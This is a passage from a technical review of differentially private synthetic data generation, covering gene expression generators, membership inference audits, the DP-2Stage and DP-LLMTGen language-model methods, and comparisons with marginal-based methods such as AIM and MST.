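An ε of 100 gives almost no formal guarantee. The factor e^100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so an output that is practically impossible without a patient's record could be practically certain with it. The attacks still failed because real attackers have far less information than the guarantee assumes. It has to cover the worst case, with any table, any record, and an attacker who sees every step of the training. The clipping and noise in DP-SGD also make it harder for a model to memorise a record, even when the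 noise is too weak for a useful bound.

The result shows only that two attacks failed on average. A better attack might succeed, and a few patients can be exposed even when attacks fail on average. Chen and colleagues regarded privacy budgets of 50 and 100 as too high to be strictly private.

### What the stated budgets leave out

The study's privacy budgets do not cover every step that uses the real data. Chen and colleagues computed the means, standard deviations, bin boundaries and bin means without noise, and treated the class proportions as public. They acknowledged this and warned that protecting these steps could considerably reduce utility on such small samples. A fully private release would therefore probably have lower quality than the study reports.

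Four generators ran with default settings made for ordinary tables, because early attempts at tuning brought little improvement. The VAE had no official DP version, so the researchers tuned it with a grid search. This may have given it an advantage, and the search used real data outside the privacy budget. They did not test values of ε below 5, where the models failed to give reasonable results. All the findings come from one dataset, split in two ways into training and test data.

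In *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026) partly checked the 2024 findings by running Private-PGM at ε = 10 on the same leukaemia data and three other cancer datasets. On the leukaemia data, accuracy was 0.916, but the synthetic table preserved only 52% of the differentially expressed genes. It preserved 53% for a set of 14 AML subtypes, 67% for breast cancer, and 86% for a collection of 4,323 samples from ten kinds of cancer. This suggests that Private-PGM can do much better on a larger table with clearly distinct classes. However, they do not report false positives, which were the main problem with Private-PGM in the 2024 study.

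Filienko and colleagues contribute a way for several hospitals to train Private-PGM together. Each hospital splits its data into random-looking shares and sends them to three servers, which compute the noisy counts without seeing any patient's values. The results matched those from a single pooled table. The method still reveals the exact bin means, which they state carry no formal privacy guarantee, a limitation inherited from the 2024 study.

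### The Health Privacy Challenge

The 2024 study also contributed to the Health Privacy Challenge, a public competition at CAMDA, an annual conference on the analysis of large biological datasets. The competition's starter kit credits the study for its data pre-processing. *ELSA's Health Privacy Challenge*, from ELLIS, describes the 2025 contest as a collaboration between CISPA, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and the University of Helsinki. "Blue teams" built private generators for gene expression data, and "red teams" designed membership inference attacks against them.

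Afonja helped to organise the contest. CAMDA's *Committees* lists her on the challenge's committee in its 2025 edition and under "Organisation" in its 2026 edition, both times with her CISPA colleagues Ruta Binkyte and Mario Fritz. She is also the second author of the organisers' 2026 report on the first contest. According to Filienko and colleagues, who cite that report, Private-PGM produced the most useful data of the 2025 submissions and resisted the strongest available membership attacks.

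For 2026, CAMDA asked red teams to attack synthetic datasets from the 2025 contest and added a track for single-cell data, in which each row is one cell. CAMDA's *Programme* for July 2026 lists a talk on combining Private-PGM with a VAE, the two generators that had best preserved different parts of the biology in the 2024 study.

In *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, the red team of Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacks a VAE trained without DP on the ten-cancer collection. The attacker sees only the synthetic table and a reference group of 824 other patients. The basic version of the attack checks whether a patient's record is unusually close to a synthetic row compared with the nearest reference patient, and reaches an area under the curve of 0.825.

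Tucker and colleagues improved the attack by first removing the top 100 principal components. These mainly reflect the type of cancer, which any good generator reproduces, and the remaining details are more specific to each patient. The area under the curve rose to 0.895, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack identified 60% of the patients in the training data. These figures come from a single random split. On the breast cancer data, which had no separate reference group, removing components barely improved the attack.

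This is far above the 0.614 that Chen and colleagues measured for an attacker with only the synthetic data. The datasets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests the earlier attack may have understated the risk. Tucker and colleagues did not attack the contest's DP generators, so it is unclear whether their method would also beat the 0.52 at ε = 100.

The single-cell track produced an even clearer leak. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (Giledereli, Temiz and Sattarzadeh Khanehbargh, 2026) tested scGFT, which makes a synthetic cell by altering a real one. By default, scGFT changes only the most variable genes, here 1,118 of 25,834, and copies the rest. A membership attack on this version was always right, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0. When Giledereli and colleagues replaced the copied values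 with random draws around each gene's average, the AUC fell to 0.494 with the stronger of two alteration settings, but only to 0.739 with the weaker one.

Neither version has a DP guarantee, and providing one would be hard because the training data contains about 1,300 cells per donor (633,711 cells from 490 donors). A guarantee that protects one cell would be weaker for the donor, with an ε roughly 1,300 times larger. Chen and colleagues had left single-cell data out of their study for this reason.

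## DP-2Stage and language models under differential privacy, 2024 to 2026

The generators in the gene expression study had to learn everything from the private table. A language model has already trained on a large body of text, and may have learned from it, for example, that husbands are married. In *DP-2Stage*, Afonja, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether this earlier training helps a model learn a table under differential privacy, using GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

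### Rows as text

GPT-2 predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so a table must first be converted to text. Afonja and colleagues used the format of GReaT, a 2023 method that trains GPT-2 on tables without privacy protection. This format writes every cell as a column name, the word "is", a value and a comma, so a row might begin "age is 32, sex is female,". The tokens are column names ("age", "sex"), connecting tokens ("is" and the comma) and values ("32", "female"), which are the only tokens that differ from person to person.

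To produce a synthetic row, the researchers gave the trained model an opening such as "income is" and let it generate the rest. They discarded incomplete rows and tried again.

DP-SGD clips a single gradient for the whole row, so it does not distinguish between these tokens. Column names and connecting tokens take up part of the clipped gradient, and a training step that mainly teaches the format uses as much of the privacy budget as one that teaches the values. Afonja and colleagues suspected that direct DP training wastes much of its budget this way. Their evidence was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Under DP, it was hard to reduce GPT-2's perplexity even on column names and connecting tokens, which reveal almost nothing about anyone.

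### The two stages

DP-2Stage teaches the format before the model receives any private rows. In the first stage, GPT-2 trains for five epochs on a stand-in table, without noise. Afonja and colleagues tried two kinds of stand-in:

- *Variant U* uses artificial rows with the private table's column names. It draws each value uniformly and independently from that column's range or list of categories. If ages run from 17 to 90, every age in between is equally likely, and age has no connection with income.
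- *Variant O* uses an unrelated public table. Before training on census records, for instance, the model might learn from rows about flight distances and seat comfort.

In the second stage, the model trains on the private table for ten epochs with DP-SGD. The loss for a row is

L = −λ · Σ log p(value tokens) − (1 − λ) · Σ log p(other tokens)

where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. With λ = 0.65, an error on a value token counts almost twice as much as the same error on a column name or connecting token.

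### Results at ε = 1

The researchers tested DP-2Stage on Adult (about 31,000 training rows), the Texas hospital data (about 60,000) and a survey of airline passengers (about 104,000). They treated each dataset in turn as the private table, and variant O used the other two as public stand-ins. They trained every model five times and generated four synthetic tables from each run.

The researchers measured utility as machine learning efficacy, using the F1 score averaged over logistic regression and XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees). For fidelity, they reused histogram intersection from the MargCTGAN paper and added a version for pairs of columns. The table gives results at ε = 1. All scores are out of 100, and standard deviations follow the F1 scores. For variant O, the results shown are for the public table that led to the higher F1.

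| Generator | Adult, F1 | Adult, histogram | Airline, F1 | Airline, histogram | Texas, F1 | Texas, histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-GAN | 33.5 ± 20 | 63.7 | 40.2 ± 24 | 44.7 | 13.7 ± 16 | 68.3 |
| DP-VAE | 0.0 ± 0 | 61.8 | 26.5 ± 28 | 41.8 | 0.0 ± 0 | 77.9 |
| DP-CTGAN | 42.2 ± 20 | 75.7 | 67.1 ± 8 | 78.7 | 63.9 ± 11 | 84.7 |
| GPT-2, direct DP training | 27.8 ± 15 | 85.7 | 60.5 ± 7 | 90.3 | 55.4 ± 10 | 92.3 |
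| GPT-2, variant U | 21.2 ± 12 | 86.7 | 68.5 ± 9 | 90.7 | 23.5 ± 14 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, variant O | 31.6 ± 13 | 86.9 | 55.2 ± 18 | 92.5 | 74.8 ± 4 | 91.7 |
| MST | 39.6 ± 19 | 87.0 | 72.2 ± 6 | 68.2 | 81.7 ± 0 | 99.0 |
| AIM | 59.6 ± 6 | 88.4 | 77.3 ± 5 | 68.1 | 84.5 ± 1 | 98.9 |

The two-stage method's clearest success was variant O on Texas, where F1 rose from 55.4 to 74.8. The improvement was large for both predictors and with either public table. Variant U cut F1 to 23.5 on the same data. On Airline, variant U did better than direct training and variant O did worse.

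On Adult, DP-CTGAN beat every version of GPT-2 on utility, but GPT-2 produced more realistic columns and pairs of columns. The utility scores are poor in absolute terms. About 24% of the people in the test data earn over $50,000, so a predictor that labelled everyone a high earner would score about 39, higher than the average for any version of GPT-2. Variant U's area under the curve was 48.9, no better than guessing. Its synthetic records had plausible incomes and jobs but largely lost the relationship between them.

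For direct training on Adult, the standard deviation of ±15 comes mostly from averaging two predictors with very different scores, 41.6 ± 5 for logistic regression and 13.9 ± 7 for XGBoost. DP-CTGAN's ±20 reflects real instability, since its scores varied by about that much for each predictor separately. With logistic regression alone, variant O matched DP-CTGAN when it was trained on the Airline data first, scoring 45.9 against 45.8.

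DP substantially lowered the scores of both CTGAN and GPT-2. Without DP, CTGAN scored 59.5 on Adult and GPT-2 scored 68.9, close to the 69.9 for real data. With DP, GPT-2 lost more than half of its score.

Afonja and colleagues suggest that variant U overfits when the stand-in resembles the private table, so training does little to make the model learn real correlations. A related explanation is that independent columns train the model to treat income as unrelated to education or age, and the noisy second stage then has to undo this. Neither explains why variant U did best on Airline. That table is the largest and has nearly balanced classes, which may have helped.

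### Measuring the headline gains

The paper's abstract and introduction report that the two-stage method improves on direct training by 12–25% in F1 and 1–3% in histogram intersection. The histogram figures match the results table, but the best variant's F1 gains in the table are 14% on Adult, 13% on Airline and 35% on Texas, and the Texas gain is above the reported range.

These gains also depend on picking the best variant for each dataset after testing on real data. A data owner would not know in advance which variant to use, and comparing them on the private table would use up privacy budget. The wrong choice can greatly reduce performance, as on Texas, where variant U lost 58% of the F1 score.

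Part of the gain on Adult comes from the weighted loss rather than the extra stage. The main comparison uses λ = 0.65 for the two-stage models but the default loss for direct training. When Afonja and colleagues used λ = 0.65 for both, the F1 of direct training on Adult rose from 27.8 to 28.9, which reduces the best variant's gain from 14% to 9%. On Airline, the weighting made almost no difference to direct training. They did not report this test for Texas.

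Raising the privacy budget to ε = 8 improved GPT-2's results only slightly. On Adult, variant O with the Airline stand-in rose from 30.4 to 33.4 and variant U from 21.2 to 22.4, both below DP-CTGAN's 46.5. On Airline, variant U rose from 68.5 to 71.9 and stayed ahead of DP-CTGAN's 67.7. There are no results for Texas at this budget. The small improvement on Adult suggests that the training settings were also a problem. Afonja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively tune the batch size, learning rate or clipping, all of which matter under DP, and that they did not try larger models.

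### Column order

GReaT shuffles the columns at every training step, so "age is 32, sex is female" may become "sex is female, age is 32" the next time. This stops the model from relying on an arbitrary order. Without DP, shuffling raised F1 on Airline from 76.5 to 89.6. Under DP, shuffling mostly made results worse. It lowered variant U's F1 on Airline from 68.5 to 48.8 and raised perplexity on the values for every DP model. Afonja and colleagues therefore kept the order fixed in their main experiments.

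Their evidence is weaker for direct training and variant O, because generating rows with shuffling took so long that they compared single training runs. Single runs can be misleading here, since variant O on Airline without shuffling scored 73.2 in the run they compared but averaged 55.2 over five runs.

The generation times also complicate the original diagnosis, because they suggest that fixing the column order solves much of the format problem without a second stage. With shuffling, generating one synthetic version of Adult took five hours after direct training and six with variant O, but only 14 minutes with variant U. The paper's claim that variant U is up to 21 times faster comes from these times. With a fixed order, all three took 10 or 11 minutes, about the same as GPT-2 without DP. If direct DP training had left the model unable to write complete rows, constant rejections would have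 slowed generation.

GPT-2 is still slower to train than a GAN. Without DP, on the same hardware and dataset, CTGAN took about 10 minutes to train for 300 epochs, while GPT-2 took about two hours for 10 epochs. Training with DP takes even longer.

### The privacy gap in variant U

Variant O keeps its full guarantee as long as the public table really is public, because only the second stage uses private rows. Variant U takes its ranges and categories from the private table without adding noise, so its stated ε does not cover the whole procedure.

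For example, only one person in Adult is from "Holland-Netherlands". Including their record in the table adds the country to the list of categories, and the first stage then generates it as often as "United-States". Without their record, the country never appears. The first-stage model could therefore reveal whether this person's record was used, however much noise the second stage adds. Taking the categories from a public codebook would avoid this.

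Afonja and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose using a small part of the privacy budget to compute the ranges and categories. They had already done something similar for the competing DP-CTGAN, DP-GAN and DP-VAE, using ε = 0.1 to prepare numerical columns. Variant U's ranges used none of its privacy budget, so the comparison slightly favours it.

### DP-LLMTGen

Tran and Xiong (2024) developed a very similar method, DP-LLMTGen, at about the same time in *Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis using Large Language Models*. It also trains the model on artificial rows to learn the format, then on the private table with DP-SGD. The first stage resembles variant U, with correct column names, categories and ranges, but Tran and Xiong assume that this information is public. Afonja and colleagues took the weighted loss they use from this paper.

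Tran and Xiong added a second loss for numbers. The usual loss treats tokens as unrelated symbols, so if the correct value is 10.0, it can penalise 10.1 as heavily as 99.9. The second loss converts the predicted tokens back into a number and penalises its squared distance from the correct one. They also used a much larger model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. DP-SGD adds noise to every trained weight, so training fewer weights reduces the total noise.

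On Adult at ε = 1, predictors trained on DP-LLMTGen's rows reached an area under the curve of 0.879, compared with 0.616 for those trained on rows from the best GPT-2 variant in the DP-2Stage paper. The data splits and predictors differ, but the large gap suggests that a random first stage can still lead to useful data, and that the model and training method matter more.

Tran and Xiong concluded that DP-LLMTGen outperforms marginal-based methods under tight privacy budgets. They compared it with three such methods, RAP, RAP++ and GSD, but not with MST or AIM.

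### MST and AIM

MST and AIM add noise to tables of counts, called marginals, and use Private-PGM to turn them into a synthetic table. *SoK* (2026) explains that MST, which won a 2018 competition run by the US standards agency NIST, chooses all its column pairs at the start. AIM works in rounds, each time measuring the marginal that most reduces the error of its current model.

Afonja and colleagues included both methods in an appendix. AIM had the highest F1 of all the DP generators on all three datasets. It scored 59.6 on Adult, about the same as CTGAN without privacy (59.5), and 84.5 on Texas, slightly above GPT-2 without privacy (83.9). AIM also preserved correlations best. They sorted the correlations into four bands, from low to strong, and measured the share of column pairs that fell in the same band in the real and synthetic tables. On Adult, this was 86.4% for AIM and 55.6% for the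 best GPT-2 variant.

The exception was fidelity on Airline, where AIM's histogram intersection was 68.1 and variant O's was 92.5. Afonja and colleagues attribute this to the table's numerical columns, which make up 19 of its 24. Marginal-based methods like AIM have to sort numbers into bins, and the choice of bins may explain the low score. In *CoRTeC*, Nnona ran AIM with different bins on the same split of Adult. AIM's histogram intersection rose from 88.4 to 97.2 and its score for pairs of columns from 77.1 to 93.1, well above every GPT-2 variant. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on Airline.

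Baseline scores for DP-CTGAN vary even more between papers. Youssef and Woźniak (2026), in *PATE-TabTransGAN*, quote the original DP-CTGAN study's area under the curve of 0.510 on Adult at ε = 3. Afonja and colleagues measured 0.780 at the stricter ε = 1. Rankings within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Language models against marginal-based methods in 2026

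*CoRTeC* contains the most direct later test of DP-2Stage. Nnona was promoting a competing method, but used the original code, and a rerun of variant O on the original split at ε = 1 gave an F1 of 26.2, reasonably close to the published 30.4. The main experiments used ε = 2 and added NHANES, a US health survey with 2,999 training rows in which the task is to predict high blood sugar. These are the areas under the curve for random forests trained on 1,000 synthetic rows:

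| Source of the training rows | Adult | NHANES |
|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 0.892 | 0.752 |
| AIM | 0.888 | 0.714 |
| MST | 0.818 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with DP | 0.845 | 0.516 |
| DP-2Stage | 0.485 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no private data | 0.860 | Not tested |

Nnona trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, using most of the DP-LLMTGen procedure. It did far better than GPT-2 on Adult but was close to guessing on the smaller health survey. These results come from one split of each dataset, and Nnona left out the extra loss for numbers, which probably puts DP-LLMTGen at a disadvantage. In a separate test on Adult at ε = 1, AIM reached an area under the curve of 0.902, compared with the 0.879 that Tran and Xiong published for their own version of DP-LLMTGen.

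Gemini, in the last row of the table, received only a one-line description of Adult, its column names and the two income labels, yet its rows trained better predictors than those of Qwen3-14B. About 70% of Gemini's rows were exact copies of the first 25 rows of the public Adult file. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a language model's score on a well-known dataset may reflect what it memorised before DP training and be a poor measure of what it learned during that training. Tran and Xiong considered this risk and found no significant contamination in Llama-2. Three of their five datasets were also released after that model's training data ended.

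Other researchers have tried using language models without training them on private rows. In Private Evolution, a model generates candidate rows, noisy counts record how many private rows are closest to each candidate, and the model then generates more rows like the candidates with the highest counts. *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025), by Swanberg and colleagues, adapted this method to tables, but *CoRTeC* reports that the adaptation did not improve on simple baselines. Nnona's method gives a language model noisy counts and prompts it for rows that match them. On the Adult dataset, Private-PGM produced more accurate columns and column pairs from the same counts, and predictors trained on its rows did at least as well on average.

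Most recent papers still favour marginal-based methods. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses AIM and MST to study fairness because benchmarks consistently put marginal-based methods ahead of deep generators on tabular data. *Differentially Private Paired Table-Image Multimodal Synthesis* (2026) notes that generators trained with DP-SGD generally reproduce marginals less accurately. Tran and Xiong have also become more cautious. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Backurs and colleagues, 2026), which Tran co-wrote, reports that language models have narrowed the gap but still lag behind.

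That paper also gives a reason to doubt the benchmarks. Marginal-based methods measure only a few columns at a time, because the number of possible value combinations grows so fast with each added column that the noise would swamp the counts. Tran and colleagues found that this limit hardly matters on Adult, where deep decision trees typically predict less than 1% better than shallow ones. They then built artificial tables in which the label depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even. Such a label can't be predicted from any incomplete set of features, and the leading methods soon failed as the number of features grew.

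Their alternative, Tab-PE, is a version of Private Evolution without a language model. It starts from random rows and makes random changes to them, and each private record counts as a vote for the nearest candidates. Because each vote compares whole rows, Tab-PE can capture relationships among many columns. It was up to 10% more accurate than AIM on datasets with such relationships and ran up to 28 times faster. On Adult, AIM was slightly more accurate, at 83.4% against 82.2%.
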